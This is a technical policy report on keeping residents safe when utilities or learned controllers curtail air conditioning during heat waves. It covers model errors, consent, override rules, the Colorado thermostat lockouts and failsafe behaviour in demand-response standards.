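The simplest solution is to send the thermostat a setpoint instead of an "off" command. The thermostat then restarts the cooling by itself when the room reaches that temperature. *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learned controller that sends setpoints clipped to a fixed range. In winter, Mulayim and colleagues similarly blocked any setpoint below 17°C, whether from the learned or the predictive controller. A summer version would block any setpoint above the heat limit.

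More elaborate filters replace an unsafe command with the nearest one that a model predicts is safe. In one power-network application that *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites, such a filter still left voltage violations of up to about 1% of the normal voltage. The review concludes that these filters need a separate fallback.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) found that learned filters greatly reduced violations in simulated robot tasks but had no formal guarantee. A filter that checked whether a robot car could still stop did have a guarantee, because a stationary car was safe. The closest equivalent in a home is full cooling, which is safe only if the air conditioner works and is large enough.

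*Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) instead calculates a safety certificate after training. The certificate depends on how sharply the building's temperature and the policy's commands can change. The method uses recorded data to estimate how sharply the temperature can change, so a certificate based on data from mild weather may not hold in a heat wave.

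*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live trials of a learned controller on the cooling systems of two commercial buildings, lasting about three months each. When the controller had no safe action, it returned control to the building's existing rules. A controller in a home could do the same, returning control to the resident's ordinary thermostat schedule.

### When the model of the home is wrong

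Every method above depends on a measured temperature and a model, and errors in either can leave a room too hot while the software reports no breach.

#### A sensor in the wrong place

If a bedroom is 2°C warmer than the hallway where the thermostat hangs, four hours with the hallway at the 26°C limit expose the bedroom to eight degree-hours above the limit that the log doesn't record. Mulayim and colleagues had a similar problem. Their software used a sensor in the air duct, but the heat pump followed the thermostat's own sensor elsewhere in the house. The thermostat often reached its target first and stopped the heat pump too early. In summer, that would end the cooling while other rooms were still hot.

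Shi and Jones improved their measurement by combining air and floor temperatures and adjusting the result to match what residents reported. That helps with comfort, but it relies on residents noticing the heat, so it cannot replace a bedroom sensor.

#### An air conditioner that is too small

If its model overstates cooling capacity, the controller will plan a recovery that the air conditioner can't deliver. Humidity makes this more likely, because the air conditioner uses part of its capacity to remove moisture. In the Indiana house, Pergantis and colleagues initially assumed that 14% of the cooling would go to removing moisture, but the real share was 21%. With the same error, the example home would be at about 25.5°C instead of 24°C at full power. A dirty filter or an old compressor would reduce capacity further.

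The controller can detect this from its own data. If the unit has run continuously for an hour and the room is still warming, the controller should lower its estimate of the unit's capacity and stop scheduling pauses.

#### One model for many homes

Fitting a model to each house takes skilled labor. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that one day of an engineer's time could cost more than $1,000, as much as several years of energy savings in a typical home. A large program therefore has a strong incentive to use one average model for every house.

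Suppose nine homes in ten have a 20-hour time constant and one has a 5-hour constant. A model using the average, 18.5 hours, predicts 27.5°C after four hours without cooling, just below the 82°F (27.8°C) ceiling. The homes with the 5-hour constant reach 33.9°C. A model based on the average can therefore be nearly right for most homes and still underestimate the temperature by more than 6°C in the ones most likely to overheat.

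Limited information also reduces the benefit to the grid. *Residential Peak Load Reduction via Direct Load Control under Limited Information* (Kaiser, Valverde and Hug, 2026) simulated the control of heat pumps, water heaters and electric cars. The scheme achieved 43.3% of the summer peak reduction possible with perfect knowledge.

Defining tolerance relative to each user's setting can also be a mistake, because the homes that are already warm then get hottest. *A Robust Optimization Approach for Demand Response Participation of Fixed-Frequency Air Conditioners* (2025) lets simulated rooms drift 3°C either way. Its method guards against outdoor temperature errors of only up to 0.3°C. Shi and Jones simulated forecast errors with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 1.5°C from the first step.

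#### Weather outside the training data

The time constant is uncertain. Pergantis and colleagues worked in the same 1920s house as Mulayim and colleagues, so their models should roughly agree, but they imply different time constants. In the summer study, the original fit implies 6.6 hours and the recalibrated one 3.8. In winter, the predictive controller's model implies 4.5 hours and the learned controller's model 2.6.

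These short time constants mainly describe the house's air and lightweight contents. The walls and floors warm more slowly and hold the air temperature down during the first hours without cooling. The winter predictive model assumed this heavy material stayed at a constant temperature, which would be optimistic on the fourth day of a heat wave. By that model's figures, walls 4°C warmer than assumed would raise the final air temperature by about 2.6°C.

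A learned model can also get the direction of a physical effect wrong. In Mulayim and colleagues' test, online learning made the estimated effect of the sun negative, so the model implied that sunshine cools the house. The rest of the model kept the controller's behavior reasonable in winter. In July, the same mistake would leave the model unable to account for the heat that comes through the windows each afternoon.

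Unusual indoor conditions can also make a model's predictions wrong. In *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), researchers trained a cooling controller while students occupied a space, then tested it after they had left, with heat lamps in their place. The model overestimated the air temperature and the system cooled too much. Retraining corrected this. If the model had underestimated the temperature instead, the room would have been too warm.

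*ADAPT* (2026) notes that existing methods for moving a learned controller to a new building offer limited guarantees when the weather goes beyond the training data. In simulation, its own method did better than the alternatives when transferred between summer and winter, and between Stockholm and Arizona. *Reinforcement Learning (RL) Meets Urban Climate Modeling* (2025) found that climate strongly affected both a controller's performance and how well it worked in another city.

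Routine checks may not catch the problem. *From Data to Valves* (2026) describes a learned valve controller that retrains every night. The software scores each new version on data from Sundays it has not trained on, and staff can restore the old version by copying a file. These precautions are sensible, but good scores on mild Sundays would be weak evidence that the controller can handle a heat wave. A better test would add the hottest days on record and simulated days several degrees hotter. When the forecast goes beyond anything in the training data, the controller should revert to a fixed setpoint at or below the limit.

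### What the tests found

Few of these controllers have run in occupied homes, and most of those tests took place in winter.

| Test | Setting | Energy saved | Temperature and comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pergantis and colleagues, predictive | Occupied Indiana house, cooling, 2023 | 14% (range 7–21%) | One report of mild discomfort in 38 days |
| Mulayim and colleagues, predictive | Same house, heating, 2023 | 18.1% | Average of 19.1°C, against a preferred 19.5°C |
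| Mulayim and colleagues, learned | Same house, heating, 2025 | 20.9% | Average of 18.3°C; three reports of discomfort |
| Shi and Jones, predictive with a budget | Occupied Swiss house, heating, 2026 | No fair comparison, because the weather differed | 1.4 to 2.7 degree-hours a day below the comfort range |

The 2023 cooling test is the most relevant to a heat wave. The controller's target was 23°C, and it could let the house drift by up to 3°C, so its upper bound happened to match the 26°C limit. On 14 of the 38 days it also tried to keep the air conditioner below 2.5 kW from 4 to 8 p.m., and it reduced the peak in those hours by 88%. But the house had a modern heat pump and insulated walls, and the occupants were graduate students, whose comfort reports are no evidence that an 80-year-old would be safe.

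The winter test shows that a stated preference is an unreliable limit. Two of the three complaints about the learned controller came when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had requested for that time.

Researchers also measure violations in different ways, which makes the controllers hard to compare. In the physical test with heat lamps, violations fell from 1.04 to 0.07 degree-hours a day. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) instead reports the share of time above 27°C for two learned cooling controllers. In August, the weaker one exceeded 27°C 2.15% of the time, and the better one a twelfth as often. September was the worst month for both, and the weaker one was above 27°C for 8.89% of the time, or about 64 hours. These percentages don't show how hot the rooms became. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building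 HVAC Control* recommends reporting violations in the same terms as the promised guarantee. For a heat limit, that means reporting the highest temperature and the degree-hours in each home.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested a learned heating controller in simulated buildings with deteriorated conditions, where it coped well but used more energy in every case. A cooling controller that uses more energy in a leaky house is doing what the resident needs, so a utility should not treat the extra consumption as a fault.

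There is much less evidence for using language models as controllers. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 studies published up to March 2026. Four reached the pilot stage, none reported sustained operation, and the review judged none ready for immediate use. In the best-known trial, a language model chose the setpoints in a real office. *ThermoLLM* (2026) reported that energy use fell by 47.9% and dissatisfaction with comfort by 26.3%. Those are large gains, but office workers can complain, put on a sweater or go home, options that vulnerable people may not have.

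Most of this research in homes concerns scheduling appliances. Jonah, Moses and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Agentic Home Energy Management*, compared five language models with a conventional optimizer and found that a cheap schedule was not necessarily safe or even feasible. They recommend that separate, deterministic software check every schedule before any device acts on it. *Agentic AI Home Energy Management System* (2025) left heating and cooling out of its tests but also calls for device-level limits that hold regardless of the model's output. Although a stronger language model would make fewer mistakes, a setpoint cap in the thermostat costs almost nothing and works with any model.

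## Running a thermostat event and letting people override it

A heat limit in the controller can fail if a sensor reads low or the air conditioner is too weak. The resident is then the last safeguard, but can act only if they know the home is in a program, notice the event and are able to cancel it.

### Enrollment and consent

People join a program through their utility, their electricity retailer or the maker of their thermostat. Those who join through the maker can easily forget that a power company is involved. Smart Savers Texas, which EnergyHub runs, recruits through thermostat makers and rewards participants with sweepstakes entries, according to PolitiFact. Its customers agree to "brief, limited adjustments" two to eight times a summer, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports.

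In June 2021, when the Texas grid was short of power, some participants complained that a company had changed their thermostats without their knowledge. Brandon English of Deer Park, near Houston, told the television station KHOU that his wife and baby daughter had woken from a nap sweating, in a house that had warmed to 78°F (25.6°C). That is just under the 26°C limit for people at high risk, although the limit comes from trials of older adults, not babies. The case is better evidence of poor consent than of dangerous heat. But they slept while the house warmed, and they might have slept through a larger rise too.

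KPRC 2 (2022), another Houston station, reported a similar case a year later. A customer named O'Loughlin had installed a free smart thermostat mailed by his retailer, TriEagle Energy, without knowing that by doing so he agreed to let the company adjust it. He later admitted that he should have read the fine print.

Some common sales methods make such surprises likely. The consulting firm Guidehouse compared eight utilities when it evaluated AC Rewards, Xcel Energy's thermostat program in Colorado. The evaluation, which accompanies Xcel's *Summary of 60-Day Notice* (2022), lists default enrollment as an effective feature of utilities' online stores, meaning that thermostat buyers join the program unless they uncheck a box. EnergyHub's terms for a Kentucky program allow it to re-enroll customers automatically in later seasons. These methods bring in more homes, which helps the grid, but people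 who didn't actively choose to take part are unlikely to think of the utility as the cause when their house gets hot.

Utilities can improve consent without making it harder to sign up. Some new AC Rewards customers were unsure whether they had enrolled, so Guidehouse recommended an automatic confirmation email. A utility could also send a reminder each spring that states the maximum temperature increase, the maximum event length and any circumstances in which the utility can block an override.

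Households can also set their own limits. Ecobee thermostats have a slider that lets users choose how many degrees of change to allow. About 80% of those users accept 2°F (1.1°C) or more, according to *Unmasking the Role of Remote Sensors in Comfort, Energy and Demand Response* (2024), so the utility still gets a useful reduction in demand when people have this choice.

### Calling the event and giving notice

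A utility may call an event to prevent a shortage or to avoid buying expensive power. Sacramento's municipal utility, SMUD, calls events for both reasons, up to 15 times between June and September. Liddell, Austin and Chakraborty report in *Smart Thermostat DR Gets a Makeover* that the high temperature on SMUD's event days averaged 99 to 103°F (37 to 39°C), depending on the year. Events therefore fall on days when a failed air conditioner or a faulty sensor would do the most harm. During an official heat warning, a utility could reasonably cancel events that only save money and keep those that help prevent an outage.

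Many participants never learn that an event is happening. In 2020, AC Rewards customers got advance notice only through their thermostat's app. Guidehouse surveyed about 200 of them after events, and 44% knew that one had taken place. In an end-of-season survey, 21% said they had learned of events in advance through the app. Many more found out from the thermostat's display or because the room got warmer.

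Sending more messages can backfire. *Beyond Automation*, by Bourg, Godinez and colleagues, reports a field test in 63 California households. One trial in spring 2025 sent thermostats a new setpoint every hour, and participants received up to seven notices per event. Thermostats rejected more commands than in any other test period, and none completed all of its commands on any test day. The researchers attribute this partly to notification fatigue.

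One message the day before a thermostat event and another when it starts would probably be enough, if the utility sends them by text or phone call as well as through the app. The messages also need to reach whoever is at home in the afternoon, because an account holder who reads an alert at work may not think to call their grandmother.

### Pre-cooling

An early Southern California Edison program cooled homes by a few degrees in the hour before an event, according to LAist's *Thousands give up control of home thermostats during a heat wave*. Xcel pre-cooled homes for two hours in 2020. How much this helps depends on the building. Once the cooling is off, the heavy example home stays below 26°C for 4.5 hours if it starts at 22°C, compared with 2.4 hours if it starts at 24°C. The light example home stays below 26°C for only 67 minutes if it starts at 22°C, compared with 35 minutes at 24°C.

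The heavy home also takes much longer to pre-cool. At 32°C (90°F) outside, the warming equation gives about eight hours at full power to cool the heavy home from 24 to 22°C, compared with two hours for the light one. After two hours of pre-cooling, the heavy home is at 23.4°C, and it passes 26°C about three hours later. In a real house the air cools faster than the walls, so the thermostat may show 22°C well before the walls are cool enough to keep the house cool through the event. A utility that wants the full benefit in heavy homes has to start pre-cooling in the morning. For light homes, it needs to shorten the event or accept a smaller reduction.

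There is little evidence that pre-cooling makes people less likely to override, though program operators often say it does. Bourg and colleagues alternated summer event days with and without pre-cooling. On the pre-cooled days, fewer thermostats completed the event and slightly more people opted out, but the sample was too small to be conclusive. In Colorado, only 20% of those surveyed noticed pre-cooling. Among the few who were dissatisfied with it, ten said the home became too cold and five said it did not help during the event. Pre-cooling is useful for limiting exposure to heat, but a utility should not use it to justify a longer event.

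### Raising the setpoint or limiting the power

Most American programs raise the setpoint by 2 to 4°F (1.1 to 2.2°C) for two to four hours. The examples in the table come from Liddell and colleagues, Stream's *Empower Hours Program*, CPS Energy's *Smart Thermostat FAQs* and the Guidehouse evaluation.

| Program | Season | Size and length | Override |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMUD, Sacramento | June to September, at most 15 events | Up to 4 hours; the thermostat maker sets the increase | Always |
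| Stream, a Texas retailer | When local demand is high | Up to 4°F for up to 4 hours | Yes |
| CPS Energy, San Antonio | May to September, usually on weekdays | Usually between 3 and 7 p.m. | At the thermostat or in an app; for one model, only by phone and three times a summer |
| Xcel, Colorado (2020) | June to August, 15 events | 4°F for 4 or 6 hours | Yes, except in some emergencies |

Most of the savings come early. If an event raises the setpoint from 24 to 26.2°C, the air conditioner stays off until the home reaches the new setting, which takes 39 minutes in the light example home and about 2.6 hours in the heavy one. The light home's air conditioner then runs at about 2.6 kW to hold that temperature, saving less than 0.4 kW for the rest of the event. Extending an event from four to six hours therefore saves little more in light homes but leaves their residents in the heat for two more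 hours. Guidehouse advised Xcel to limit events to four hours and to avoid calling them on consecutive days.

Queensland's PeakSmart program limits the air conditioner's power instead. The Australian state's network companies, Energex and Ergon, pay households that have a signal receiver on the air conditioner. On a few very hot days, they send a signal over the power lines to reduce the unit's power. The Australian standard for such equipment has three levels: the compressor is off, limited to half its rated consumption, or limited to three-quarters. The air conditioner keeps cooling at the two milder levels, and the method needs no internet connection, but the resident has no button to cancel the signal.

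A power limit also does not cap the indoor temperature. If the example homes ran their air conditioners at half power on a 38°C afternoon, the heavy home would reach 25.6°C after four hours and the light home would reach 29°C (84°F). With a raised setpoint, neither would exceed 26.2°C. A household in a light building is therefore safer with the raised setpoint, if its air conditioner can maintain that temperature.

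The same risk exists in some American programs. Xcel Energy's 2019 terms for Minnesota allowed it to either raise the setpoint or switch the compressor off for 15 minutes in every 30. The second option has roughly the same effect as running the compressor at half power.

### How often people override, and why

Estimates of how often people override thermostat events vary with the program and how researchers count overrides. *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (2019) cites a pilot in Worcester, Massachusetts. *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response* (Sarran, Gunay and colleagues, 2021) and *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* both used records from connected thermostats.

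| Program or data | Overrides |
|---|---|
| Worcester pilot | 10% of participants in a three-hour event; up to 30% in an eight-hour event |
| Sarran and colleagues, California, 2019 | 14.8% |
| AC Rewards survey, Colorado, 2020 | 20% of everyone surveyed; 44% of those who knew about the event |
| *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events* | 35% of events |

Whether people know about an event strongly affects how often they override it. The Colorado evaluators assumed that people who did not know about an event did not override it, so the 20% figure partly reflects poor notice. A low override rate can therefore mean that people were comfortable or that they did not know an event was happening.

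Program rules also lower opt-out rates. Bourg and colleagues point out that utilities routinely remove customers who opt out often. Xcel Energy reserves the right to do this. When South Dakota's regulator asked why Xcel should pay customers who could opt out at all, the company said it tracks opt-outs in case customers "abuse" them. Removal ends a person's exposure to events, but the threat of losing the payment may stop someone from overriding when they need to.

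Prices can have the same effect. A small group of SMUD customers pay an extra $0.50 per kWh during events. Running a 3 kW air conditioner throughout a four-hour event would cost them an extra $6. That is a modest sum for most households, but a poor household may put up with the heat to avoid paying it.

Discomfort is the most common reason people give for changing the temperature, but there are many others. Pathak, Kang and colleagues (2024, *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments*) sent short phone surveys to adults in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts, some of them triggered when a person adjusted the thermostat. Of 220 replies that gave a reason for a recent action, such as changing clothes or using a fan, 118 mentioned feeling too hot or too cold. Nearly half involved something else, such as a daily routine or another person's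 wishes, and only one mentioned money. The surveys went out in autumn, outside any event, and never between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m., so they are weak evidence of what people do on a hot night.

People who override tend to act quickly. In data from 27,764 thermostats, overrides of 2°F came after about 30 minutes on average and overrides of 8°F after about 15, according to *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics*. A healthy older person's core temperature takes hours to rise much in a warm room. This suggests that discomfort prompts people to override well before they are in physical danger, but people who do not notice the heat don't get that early warning.

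An override also works only if the air conditioner has spare capacity. In *Cooling demand during a heat wave*, Shimada and Meier analyzed 11,714 California homes before and during the heat wave of September 2022. Overrides of all kinds, including those outside events, rose from about 1.5 to 2 per 100 hours of thermostat data. The share of hours in which the air conditioner ran without stopping rose from 2.8% to 7.2%. In those hours, lowering the setpoint would have produced no extra cooling.

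### People who cannot override

A guaranteed override helps only if the resident can use it. A sleeping person cannot respond until the heat wakes them, and someone with dementia may not respond at all. A person without a smartphone misses any notice the utility sends only through an app, and a guest or caregiver may not know the home is in a program.

Some rules also make it harder to override an event. CPS Energy's customers with one thermostat model have to telephone to skip an event, and they can do so only three times a summer. A heat wave could use up that allowance in a week. An old person who is already ill from the heat may also struggle to find the number or wait on hold. At a minimum, the override should work at the thermostat, without a password, an internet connection or a limit on how often people use it.

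The people in override studies are probably better off than average. AC Rewards participants tended to have higher incomes and own their houses. In Minnesota, the program excludes apartments, condominiums and mobile homes, according to Xcel Energy's *Program FAQs*. Override rates from such programs cannot show how a frail tenant in a top-floor apartment would manage.

The controller therefore needs to detect when a home is too hot without waiting for someone to complain or adjust the thermostat. Among ecobee homes that had joined the company's energy program, 73% had at least one remote sensor. If a sensor is in the room the person is using, the software can end the event when that room exceeds its temperature limit.

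### Ending the event

When an event ends, air conditioners restarting together can cause a surge called snapback. If 10,000 of them draw 3 kW each, they add up to 30 MW of load when the grid may still be short of power. The utility can avoid this by restoring the old setpoints in groups. With four groups, 15 minutes apart, the last homes wait 45 minutes longer than the first. It is safest to release homes with people at high risk first, then those furthest above their usual temperature.

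SMUD also staggers the start of some events to keep the total reduction steady. For one event in 2025, it grouped customers by their past electricity savings. Customers who had stopped saving by the third hour of earlier events took part for two hours, while those who had saved in every hour remained eligible for the full event. This makes sense for the grid, but past savings do not show how hot the homes became. A utility should therefore check indoor temperatures before assigning anyone to the longest event.

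Recovery can last well into the night. Suppose the light example home finishes an event at 26.2°C when it is 32°C outside. At full power, its air conditioner needs about an hour and a half to bring it back to 24°C, and the heavy home needs more than six hours. Both would fall below 26°C within half an hour, so a high-risk resident would spend little time above the limit. But if the event ended at 8 p.m., the heavy home would not be back at its usual 24°C until after 2 a.m. An event that ends at 6 p.m. is better for people who sleep badly in the heat.

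### The Colorado lockouts

On August 30, 2022, the temperature in the Denver area reached about 90°F (32°C) and a power plant in Pueblo had an unexpected outage. Xcel called an energy emergency and locked the thermostats of about 22,000 AC Rewards customers for several hours. This was the first lockout in the program's six years, according to Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'*. Tony Talarico tried to turn up the air conditioning at his partner's home in Arvada and found the thermostat locked at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C).

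Xcel replied that customers had joined voluntarily, in return for a $100 credit and $25 a year. 9NEWS's *Xcel took over thermostats of thousands of customers for the first time* reported that the company warned on its website that customers might be unable to override an event in a rare emergency. Talarico said he had no idea this could happen.

Dozens of customers complained on social media, and some reported indoor temperatures as high as 88°F (31°C). Techdirt's *Colorado Residents Lose Control Of Their ‘Smart’ Thermostats* (2022) described all 22,000 as sweltering at that temperature, but the reports covered only some homes, and Denver7 did not describe any check of the readings. A setpoint of 79°F would not by itself warm a room to 88°F, because the air conditioner should restart at 79°F. The gap could be explained by a weak air conditioner, a thermostat in a cooler part of the house,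 or a system that switches the compressor off at intervals. Xcel had good reason to find out the cause, since 31°C is Health Canada's critical threshold.

Lisa Bledsoe's home in Greeley reached 80°F (27°C) that afternoon. She thought the air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a repair visit, but the technician simply turned it on. Denver7 later reported that Xcel had confirmed Bledsoe was not in AC Rewards. About ten years earlier, however, she had joined Saver's Switch, an older program that turns air conditioners off and on remotely. The program had turned hers off and on for several hours that Saturday without warning. It is a plausible cause of the Tuesday problem too, though the report does not establish this. Another customer, Thomas Nunley, said his thermostat had been locked even though he had never signed up for AC Rewards.

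Guidehouse gave Xcel advice in September 2021 that could have prevented some of this. It suggested email or text notices and asked the company to consider a temperature threshold for events. In April 2022 Xcel announced that it would improve its communications and analyze setpoints and temperature thresholds. Less than five months later, customers learned of the lockout from a message on the thermostat.

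Afterward, Xcel vice president Emmett Romine agreed that the company should look for ways to improve its notices, but did not promise to end lockouts. In August 2026 Kyri Baker, another Colorado customer, tried to set her thermostat to 75°F (24°C) so her daughter could fall asleep. Xcel would not let her go below 79°F, according to Big 97.9's *Woman Blocked From Lowering Temperature By Thermostat Due To Grid Stress* (2026). The company said it used such measures as a last resort before rotating outages.

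Big 97.9 reported that Baker was in Saver's Switch, while KLIF reported that the program was AC Rewards. AC Rewards is more likely, because Saver's Switch controls the compressor and not the thermostat setting. If Baker was in AC Rewards, the case contradicts the program's current sign-up page, where Xcel Energy tells customers they can "opt out of any event, any time". The page mentions no emergency exception, so it gives customers less warning than Xcel's website did in 2022. Google also tells Xcel customers who enroll a Nest thermostat that they "will always remain in control".

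### Lockout or guaranteed override

*Quantifying the Impact of Override Behavior on a Summer Demand Response Program* examined 403 thermostats in a Southern California Edison program in 2019 and found that overrides halved the savings in cooling electricity, with a growing effect as events went on. But overrides reduced the program's value for grid reliability by only 10%. A utility that counts only the lost savings may therefore overestimate its need to block overrides.

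If each of the 22,000 homes in Colorado saves 0.9 kilowatts when nobody overrides, the event saves roughly 20 megawatts. A lockout would prevent overrides from reducing that by 4 megawatts, if a fifth of homes opted out at the start, or by 10 megawatts, if overrides halved the savings. To make up for that loss with rotating outages, Xcel would have to disconnect between 1,300 and 3,300 homes at a time, assuming each uses 3 kilowatts. Those homes would lose all power, not just some of their cooling. Holding 22,000 homes at 79°F for a few hours may well be less harmful, if the air conditioners can maintain that temperature.

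That argument applies only when an outage is close. Xcel's 2019 Minnesota terms allowed a lockout only after a Level 2 alert, the stage at which a power supplier can no longer meet its customers' expected demand. Outside such an emergency, a utility can make up for overrides by enrolling more homes. If a fifth of homes override, the utility needs to enroll a quarter more homes to get the same reduction. SMUD has recruited more than 30,000 participants while always allowing overrides. At least one Michigan utility said its customers would not face a lockout like Colorado's, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential's *Michigan utilities say their customers will control their own thermostats*.

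No field study has shown that overrides prevent illness or death. The studies measured setpoints, electricity use and comfort, and their comfort results are uncertain. When Guidehouse surveyed AC Rewards customers after a day with no event, at least a third reported a change in comfort. The argument for guaranteeing an override is that it restores cooling when the air conditioner has capacity and lets people respond to problems the software cannot detect, such as a fever or a bedroom much hotter than the hallway. Allowing it has little downside outside an emergency.

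In an emergency, a reasonable compromise is to lock thermostats only in homes where nobody has reported a medical risk, and to keep the 82°F (27.8°C) ceiling in all of those homes. If 8% of the Colorado homes contained someone at high risk, exempting them would reduce the 20 megawatts of savings by about 1.6 megawatts. Many people at risk are not on any list, so locked thermostats should also have a health button that restores cooling immediately, with no proof required. Some healthy people would press it to get a cooler room. If a tenth of the locked homes did so at the start, the utility would lose roughly another 2 megawatts of savings, which it can plan for by enrolling more homes before the summer.

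## Keeping people cool when equipment, data or communications fail

A health button restores cooling only if the thermostat responds and the air conditioner works. Either can fail in a heat wave, and so can the network that carries the utility's commands. The system needs a fallback rule for each failure, and a person has to take over when automatic control can't cool the room.

### What makes a default safe

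A safe default is the action that would do the least harm if nobody corrected it for the rest of the day. In a thermostat event, that means returning to the resident's usual setpoint. If the system does this by mistake, the utility loses only one home's demand reduction, whereas prolonging the event by mistake may leave someone in a hot bedroom overnight. The thermostat has to store the default itself because it can't receive instructions over the internet when the connection is down.

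The main objection is that many homes returning to normal cooling at once could hurt the grid. If an aggregator's servers failed during an emergency and 22,000 homes resumed cooling together, the same number as in the Colorado lockout, their air conditioners could briefly draw as much as 66 megawatts. A reasonable compromise is to let most homes finish an event if the thermostat has already stored the end time and enforces the 82°F (27.8°C) ceiling by itself. Homes with someone at high risk should resume cooling immediately.

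The table applies this to five failures. Its time limits are matters of judgment.

| Failure | How it shows | Device | Utility | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The end-of-event message never arrives | The setpoint is still raised after the planned end | Restores the old setpoint at the end time it has stored | Resends the message and lists devices still in the event | An operator calls homes still on the list after 15 minutes |
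| The indoor sensor fails | The reading disappears, freezes or jumps | Switches to a second sensor and leaves the event | Keeps the home out of events until the repair | An operator asks the resident how warm the home is and arranges a replacement |
| The weather feed is missing | The newest forecast is over three hours old | Holds a fixed setpoint at or below the heat limit | Assumes a very hot day and calls no events just to save money | An operator looks up the official forecast |
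| The cloud service goes down | Thousands of thermostats go silent together | Runs its own schedule and accepts overrides at the wall | Starts no new events and sends notices by text and phone | Engineers restore the service while other staff call people at high risk |
| The air conditioner breaks | The room is still warming after an hour of cooling | Leaves the event and sounds an alarm | Orders an urgent repair | An operator calls, then sends a visitor if nobody answers |

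### Commands that outlast the event

The first failure is the easiest to prevent because a command can include an end time. Whether it does depends partly on the communication standard. OpenADR carries commands over the internet, while CTA-2045 connects an appliance to a plug-in communications module, as EPRI, a research institute that works with utilities, explains in *Communication Protocol Mapping Guide 1.0, OpenADR 2.0 to ANSI/CTA-2045-A* (2019). IEEE 2030.5 is also used to control individual devices, and AS/NZS 4755 covers appliances in Australia and New Zealand.

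| Standard | When a command ends | If contact is lost | Customer override |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenADR 2.0, as applied to air conditioners | After the duration in the message, or when the utility cancels it | The device checks its connection regularly, but no set action follows a failure | The device reports it to the utility |
| IEEE 2030.5 | At the scheduled end, at most one day after the start | The device keeps following an event it already has | Always, with an extra confirmation for "mandatory" events |
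| CTA-2045, in EPRI's thermostat specification | After its duration or an end message, and otherwise after 12 hours | Normal operation after 15 minutes, unless the event has a known duration | Always, even in a grid emergency |
| AS/NZS 4755 | When the instruction ends | One Australian guide assumes uncontrolled operation | Included in the air-conditioner and pool-pump parts |

The OpenADR entries come from AHRI's *Demand Response through Variable Capacity HVAC Systems* (2019), a voluntary standard from the air-conditioning industry. OpenADR software does not always require an event to have an end time, though; in VOLTTRON's *VEN Agent*, a program that receives OpenADR commands, it can be "None". The AHRI standard also lets the utility set a maximum temperature increase, but that limit is relative to the resident's setpoint, so it does little for homes that are already warm.

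EPRI's *Demand Response-Ready Programmable Thermostat Specification* (2014) lets a command with no set duration run for 12 hours if the end message is lost, which is too long for a heat wave. A "critical peak" command raises the setpoint by 8°F (4.4°C), so a home normally at 78°F goes to 86°F (30°C). Twelve hours at that temperature would add 48 degree-hours above the 26°C limit. A "grid emergency" command switches the system off. The specification allows the thermostat to resume cooling after an hour but does not require it. Four hours without cooling would take the light example home to 33.9°C on a 38°C afternoon.

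IEEE's *Common application functionality*, from the 2018 edition of IEEE 2030.5, has good rules for late messages. A device ignores an event that arrives after its scheduled end. If the event arrives partway through, the device joins it but keeps the original end time, so a delayed command cannot keep a home warming past that time. Early cancellation is less reliable. Devices must check for changes at least every 15 minutes, but they must not treat an event as cancelled just because it disappears from the server. If a utility cancels an event because of a heat warning, a thermostat without internet access will continue the event until its scheduled end.

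The IEEE override rules are less protective than they first appear. IEEE's *Demand Response and Load Control function set* says users can always override a command, but that devices "may" allow this when the utility has marked an event as mandatory. A manufacturer could read "may" as permission to block overrides during mandatory events. The standard's sample warning mentions financial penalties, which could deter a poor or confused resident from overriding. An override can also expire, and the device then rejoins the event, perhaps while the resident is asleep. EPRI's specification is safer because the thermostat ignores new commands for four hours after an override.

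In Australia, CSIP-Australia's *Annex C*, a guide to using IEEE 2030.5 with AS/NZS 4755 appliances, sets the failsafe at 100%, so the appliance runs without restriction. Standards Australia's draft for pool pumps, *Demand response capabilities and supporting technologies for electrical products* (2014), also defines an "automatic override" that returns the pump to normal if the control device malfunctions. This override matters more for an air conditioner than for a pool pump. Since July 2023, South Australia has required most new home air conditioners to support the three remote power levels in AS/NZS 4755, though households choose whether to join a program. The state's *Technical Regulator Guideline* (2025) adds no expiry time or override rule to those in the standard.

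During a heat wave, a thermostat should reject any command that has no end time or lasts more than four hours. A utility can test this before the summer with an EPRI procedure for water heaters that would also suit thermostats. The tester sends a command with no time limit and checks the device after 12 hours and 15 minutes, then cuts the power for a minute, then disables the connection signal for 15 minutes. The device should return to normal each time.

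Published tests do not always cover these failures. EPRI's *Performance Test Results* (2017) describes laboratory tests of one thermostat during two kinds of event. When someone pressed the override button at 75°F (24°C), cooling restarted immediately and the thermostat notified the controller. The report includes no results for a lost message or connection.

### Missing data and silent thermostats

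When a temperature sensor fails, the thermostat has no fully safe default. Leaving the cooling off overheats the room, while running it nonstop may make the room far too cold overnight. According to the warming equation, the example air conditioner at full power would eventually cool the home to 11°C when it is 25°C outside. A home with someone at high risk therefore needs a second sensor. The software can also detect a stuck reading during an event. On a 38°C day, even the heavy home warms by almost 1°C in its first hour without cooling, so a reading that stays flat for an hour is a reason to end the event.

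Missing weather data can cause subtler errors if the software fills the gap with a seasonal average. If it assumes 30°C outside when the real temperature is 38°C, it would predict that the light home reaches 25.8°C after an hour without cooling, just inside the limit for people at high risk. The home would actually reach 27.3°C. Assuming a record hot day instead would avoid this error but cause some unnecessary cooling.

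When the cloud service fails, the app stops working, notices do not arrive, and the utility cannot see indoor temperatures. A lockout is especially dangerous if the thermostat needs a message from the server to unlock. The thermostat should end the lockout itself after a set time, and the health button should work without a connection.

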